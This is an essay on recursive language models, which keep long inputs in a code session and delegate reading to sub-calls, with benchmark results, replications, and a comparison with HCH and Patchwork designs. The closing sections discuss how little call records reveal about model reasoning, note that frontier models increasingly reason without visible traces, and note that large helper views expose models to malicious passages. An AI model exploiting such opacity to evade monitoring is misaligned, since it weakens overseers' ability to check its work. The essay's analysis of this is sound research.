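Suppose the prompt is a question followed by the full text of a novel.

1. The software starts a Python session and stores the prompt in a variable called `context`. It also provides a function, `llm_query`, that sends text to a model and returns the reply.
2. The main model, or *root*, sees the length of the prompt, a short piece of its beginning, and instructions for reaching the rest.
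3. The root writes some code. The code might print a page, search for a word, or split the text and call `llm_query` on every piece.
4. The session runs the code and keeps the resulting variables. The root sees a shortened version of anything the code printed.
5. The root keeps writing code until it names a variable as its answer. The software then returns the contents of that variable to the user.

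In symbols, one turn looks like this:

$$c_t = M(h_t) \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_t) = \mathrm{REPL}(s_t, c_t) \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \,\Vert\, c_t \,\Vert\, \mathrm{Metadata}(o_t)$$

*M* is the root model, *h* is the history it reads, *c* is its code, *s* is the set of variables in the REPL session, and *o* is the printed output. The sign ‖ joins pieces of text. The novel is in *s*, but the model reads only *h*.

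To find every chapter that mentions a fire, the root could write two lines:

```python
chapters = context.split("CHAPTER")
notes = [llm_query("Does this mention a fire? " + c) for c in chapters]
```

This sends the whole novel to helpers, although the root has read almost none of it. The replies go into `notes`, which the root can search without printing it.

The root's history still grows. If its window holds *K* tokens (words or pieces of words) and each turn adds *c* tokens, the root can take at most *K*/*c* turns. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so at 2,000 tokens per turn a GPT-5 root could take at most 136 turns, each of which could start any number of calls.

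Zhang and colleagues contrast this loop with a more usual design that also has code, search and sub-calls. They find three flaws in it:

- The software puts the prompt in the model's window, so the prompt has to fit.
- The model writes out the final answer itself, so the answer can't be longer than the window either.
- The model has to write out every sub-call individually, so it can delegate a few tasks but not one task for each of 10,000 lines.

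Ought's pointers avoid the limits on prompts and answers, but Patchwork still has the limit on sub-calls, because an H types each sub-question herself. She can get around it only by having her helpers ask further helpers.

### Separating the reference from the sub-calls

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of the RLM. At depth 0, the root has the reference but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can send text to an ordinary model. At depths 2 and 3, it can also start further RLMs with sessions of their own. They used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls, on four benchmarks:

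- *CodeQA* has multiple-choice questions about large collections of program files.
- *BrowseComp-Plus* has 150 questions, each of which requires facts from several of 1,000 documents.
- *OOLONG* has 50 tasks about long lists of trivia questions. Each trivia question belongs to one of six unlabelled categories, such as "location" or "human being". A task might ask which of two categories is more common, so nearly every line matters.
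- *OOLONG-Pairs* has 20 tasks on similar lists, where each line also has a user number. The model has to list every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a location or an abbreviation.

| GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Text in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
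| Coding agent, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all the gain comes from giving the model a reference to the documents. They don't fit in its context window, but once it can search them with code, it scores 88.0 without any sub-calls. Sub-calls add only three or four points. The coding agent OpenCode, which had the documents in a file, did slightly better than the depth-1 RLM, but only by four questions out of 150.

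OOLONG shows the opposite pattern. The reference alone lowers the score from 44.0 to 36.0, and adding sub-calls raises it to 56.0. No simple program can tell that "What is a tonne?" asks for a definition, so without sub-calls the root has to guess the categories from keywords. Sub-calls let it have another model read the lines instead.

OOLONG-Pairs is the most revealing test because it is hard even though its input would fill only an eighth of GPT-5's context window. It is hard because the answer depends on almost every pair of lines and can be very long. In one example, the RLM found 131 users who met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. A short loop listed them in a few milliseconds, while a model working in plain text would have to write out each pair.

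The ability to run code, rather than the reference, probably accounts for a good part of the rise from 0.1 to 43.9. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that could run code but had the text in their context window. These scored 24.7 with a search tool and 28.4 with sub-calls.

A reference and code aren't always enough, since the coding agent had both and scored 4.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the RLM's lead on such tasks to its making sub-calls from inside code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the depth-0 RLM makes no sub-calls and still scored 43.9. The RLM's ability to return a variable as its answer may have helped, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

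On OOLONG-Pairs, runs with sub-calls cost less than runs at depth 0. The average cost per task was $0.69 at depth 0, $0.33 at depth 1 and $0.39 at depth 3, compared with $0.16 when the text was in the model's context window. On BrowseComp-Plus, a depth-1 run cost $0.99 on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75, if they fitted in its window.

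Costs vary widely from run to run. On OOLONG at depth 2, the average cost was $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median plain run, but a few long runs made the RLM more expensive on average.

### Good runs and bad runs

One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew of fish and vegetables. GPT-5 had 1,000 documents, or 8.3 million tokens. Its first piece of code searched them for words including "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "Agoo", a town in the Philippines, neither of which was in the question. A passage in one document looked promising, so GPT-5 had a sub-call read the document and used two more sub-calls to check the answer. The answer was right, and the run cost eight cents.

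GPT-5 found the right document quickly because it already knew a lot about Filipino food and festivals. It therefore met the requirement that H can tell which part to open next. Without this knowledge, a root could have searched for "festival" or sent all 1,000 documents to helpers, but either would have taken more work.

Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, was less successful on an OOLONG-Pairs task. It had helpers label the lines, computed the pairs and stored a complete list in a variable. It then checked the list repeatedly and redid the work with new sub-calls five times. Instead of using the variable, it finally wrote its own answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

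On an OOLONG task, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made a separate sub-call for every line of a list of 3,182 questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the model sometimes made hundreds or thousands of calls for a simple task where GPT-5 made about ten. They warned the model in its instructions to batch its calls.

More levels of recursion often made Qwen3-Coder worse. Its score fell from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3 on CodeQA, and from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2 on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors. Any level that writes code can make mistakes, and these affect the levels above.

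They also tried the RLM on *LongCoT-mini*, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as an RLM. Running as an RLM raised its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. They then added detailed hints telling the root to draw up a graph of the parts, send each part to a sub-call, check every answer and do no mathematics itself. These hints raised the overall score to 65.6%, and the RLM beat the plain model in all five subjects. So GPT-5.2 could decompose problems well, but it often needed people to describe the method first.

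### Replications and variants

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2026) repeated three of the four tests and concluded that recursion is not the main source of the gains. With GPT-5, the system scored higher without sub-calls than with them on CodeQA (65.2 against 59.5) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7 against 86.0). Sub-calls helped slightly on OOLONG.

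In the original tests on CodeQA, sub-calls raised GPT-5's score by 4 points and lowered Qwen3-Coder's by 10, but in the replication they lowered GPT-5's by about 6 points and raised Qwen3-Coder's by 6. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, and neither result is strong evidence about whether sub-calls help there. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where sub-calls helped GPT-5 most.

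The model also wrote eight different programs for each question. The method kept the programs that agreed on the most common answer, then picked one by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Without any sub-calls, this raised GPT-5's scores to 74.1 on CodeQA and 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus. Part of the improvement may come from making eight attempts instead of one, but the result still suggests that choosing a good way to go through the text can matter more than being able to make sub-calls.

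Alizadeh and colleagues tested a wider set of tasks and found that recursion helped more with code and structured data than with documents and long dialogues. This is consistent with Ought's trouble with film reviews. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that the recursive version often did worse than the plain model on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reported similar losses with two other models on inputs that fitted in the window. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG with the text in its window, but 60.0 with an RLM at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. On a simple search task, DeepSeek v3.2 found the hidden number every time without an RLM, but only 70% of the time at depth 2, and the average run time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

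DeepSeek's score on OOLONG also rose from 0.0 to 42.1, but Wang found that the plain model had worked out the answers and scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Each condition had only 20 samples and one run, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

One of DeepSeek's mistakes shows how a reference can fail. The question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. At depth 2, the model answered from its training instead of from the text, giving 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A model can also fail to use text that is already in its context window, but a model given a reference has to take an extra step to read any of the text.

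Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, stopped the model from writing the control code. A planner chooses from a small library of tested operations, such as splitting a text, filtering the pieces and combining the results. The model reads only the final pieces. If the planner divides a text of *n* tokens into *k* parts at each level until no part is longer than *τ*, the number of levels is

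$$d = \lceil \log_k (n/\tau) \rceil$$

For example, splitting a 128,000-token text four ways at each level until the pieces are 8,000 tokens long takes two levels and 16 calls on the pieces. The software determines these numbers before it starts, so the process can't run forever.

This version beat the ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons and was up to 4.1 times faster. The weakest models gained most. The idea resembles Affable's exported code, which also followed fixed steps once people had supplied them. The drawback is that somebody has to choose suitable operations in advance, so the planner couldn't, for example, have guessed the name of a Filipino town and searched for it.

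### Newer models and the growing history

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested an older and a newer open-weight model on eight sets of long-text tasks. The averages were:

| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the window | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Reference, no sub-calls | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| Reference and sub-calls | 15.3 | 46.1 |
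| Reference and sub-calls, after reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

The reference made the older model worse, and sub-calls didn't help it. The newer model gained six points from the reference and almost ten more from sub-calls. The comparison isn't exact, because the root also saw its printed output in full in the version without sub-calls. On one benchmark with texts of only about 31,000 tokens, even the newer model did better with the text in its window (58.2) than with a reference and sub-calls (53.1).

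The paper also includes a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, for comparison, but only inside an RLM. So the paper doesn't show how much the best models of 2026 gain from receiving a reference to their input.

Training improved the newer model's use of sub-calls. Claude Opus 5.5 designed kinds of practice tasks and wrote a program to solve each kind. Qwen3.8-27B then learned from about 8,000 examples of a root following such programs, plus some examples of sub-calls. Its average score rose to 58.5, the share of runs with at least one sub-call rose from 43% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from 18.4 to 6.5. Unlike distillation in Christiano's plan, this training mostly taught the model to direct a tree of calls, which still runs each time.

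The researchers also found that models trained only on short texts could handle texts 2 to 64 times longer. They attribute this to the reference, which keeps the root's history much the same for long and short texts, so the root can repeat steps it has already learned. Closed pointers made caching work for a similar reason, but the model can also adapt steps to a history that is similar rather than identical.

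Another of their experiments tested whether starting each task with a fresh history helps. They chose 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time, and joined random sets of four so that each answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks didn't interfere with one another, the model should solve all four about 90% of the time. It solved all four 55.2% of the time when it worked through them in a single growing history.

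A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a new RLM lowered this to 47.2%, but extra training in how to hand them over raised it to 77.5%. These results support giving every question a fresh workspace, as the HCH designs do, at least for models that have learned when to open one.

### Point by point against the HCH designs

| | Patchwork and Christiano's designs | Recursive Language Models |
|---|---|---|
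| Stored objects | Messages never change | The root can overwrite variables |
| Looking inside | H expands one layer at a time | Code can search or print any part |
| Record at the top | A workspace that a different person can take over at each step | One history that the same model extends every turn |
| What a helper receives | A question that can contain pointers | A copy of some text |
| What a helper returns | A message that can contain pointers | Text, which goes into a variable |
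| Waiting for answers | H can carry on with a pointer to an unfinished answer | The code waits for each call in turn |
| Repeated work | Patchwork reuses the action stored for a context | No automatic reuse, though the root can save results in variables |

Helpers in an RLM work on copies and can't modify the root's variables, so replacing fixed messages with variables matters less than it may seem. The root can still lose track of its own variables, as Qwen3-Coder did with its list of pairs. The hints for LongCoT-mini therefore include instructions for the root to keep checked answers in one dictionary and not to trust variables left over from earlier turns.

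A bigger difference is that helpers in an RLM receive text instead of pointers. Suppose a helper gets chapter nine of a book, and a character mentions "what I wrote to you in the spring". In Patchwork, she can look for the letter if the question includes a pointer to the whole book, but in an RLM she has only the text that the root sent. At depth 2 or more, a helper can have her own session with a reference to her text, but that text is still only the part the root chose.

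RLMs also lack the very small views that Christiano wanted for security. According to the root's instructions, a helper can read about 500,000 characters at once, roughly the length of a novel, so it would see a persuasive or malicious passage in full.

Neither paper's main text mentions HCH, iterated amplification or Ought. Zhang and colleagues say reasoning models inspired their work. They cite a 2021 paper, co-written by Christiano, on summarising books recursively, but only as an example of a method designed for one kind of task.

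### Tool outputs passed by reference

AI agents have the same problem when they use tools, because a tool's output normally goes into the model's context window. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) found that tool results made up 79.4% of the text in a large set of agent conversations, mostly from files the agents had read. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) saves any output longer than 8,000 characters to a file that it can reopen. This let sessions typically run for 30–40 turns before the window overflowed, up from 15–20.

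In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) at IBM came closest to Ought's original pointers. They built an agent that finds molecules similar to a given one. One of its tools produces a grid of 2,097,152 numbers that describes a molecule, and another takes a grid and searches for similar ones.

The software stores the grid and gives the model a short path to it, along with the names of the grid's two parts, `raw_grid` and `shape`. The model passes the path to the search tool, and the software replaces the path with the grid's numbers. The model never receives the numbers, much as an H can ask for the product of #1 and #2 without seeing either number.

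With references, a run used 1,234 tokens on average, compared with an estimated 20.8 million if the grid had been put in the context window. A task with an ordinary document is a fairer comparison, because no one would want a model to read that grid. When the agent listed the ingredients on a safety data sheet, references cut average token use from 6,411 to 842 and the time from 43 seconds to 11. The agent could pass along a whole object or a named part of it, but Labate and colleagues left reading selected passages for future work.

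*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lets a model use references to read and change the objects in a running Python program. It compares this with copying the objects into the prompt, using a network of papers that cite one another. For networks of fewer than 100 papers, copying was generally faster and cheaper, though less accurate. Beyond 1,000 papers, the copy no longer fitted in the prompt and the model couldn't answer any questions, while the version with references kept working.

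In the Nightjar system, mutable objects caused few problems. In 125 runs with each of two models, changing or using the program's data incorrectly caused one failure with the first model and five with the second, while reasoning mistakes caused 41 and 47. But only one model worked on the data in each test, so the tests couldn't produce the conflicts between helpers that worried Christiano.

Caching saved little time, reducing the average run with one model from 75.8 to 70.6 seconds. The test cases had different inputs, so the system could reuse only the steps that the model took before reading its input. Similarly, if an H in Patchwork opens a list before she needs to, the system can reuse fewer of her steps for other lists.

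Copies can also go out of date when an agent changes files as it works. *StateTape* (2026) describes an agent that reads a function, rewrites it, and still has the old version in its context. The system in *CORVUS* (2026) avoids this by keeping a list of the files the agent has opened and inserting their current contents before each step. Copies of Patchwork's messages don't go out of date because the messages are fixed.

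### What the call record reveals

Unlike Patchwork, an RLM keeps a record of what its root has opened. The root can look at the text only by running code, and the code and its output stay in the history. The record of the pageant question shows which document the answer came from, and the record of Qwen3-Coder's failed run shows that the model didn't return the list it had computed.

The record shows much less about why the models did what they did. The code that searched for "Agoo" doesn't show why GPT-5 chose that town. When a helper labels a trivia question "entity", the root may get back only that word. And since one call can take in a whole novel, a judgment that an HCH tree would split into thousands of small steps may appear as a single question and answer.

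Developers could ask each helper to write out its reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Sending smaller pieces to each helper would narrow down where an unexplained judgment was made, but would not show how the helper reached it.
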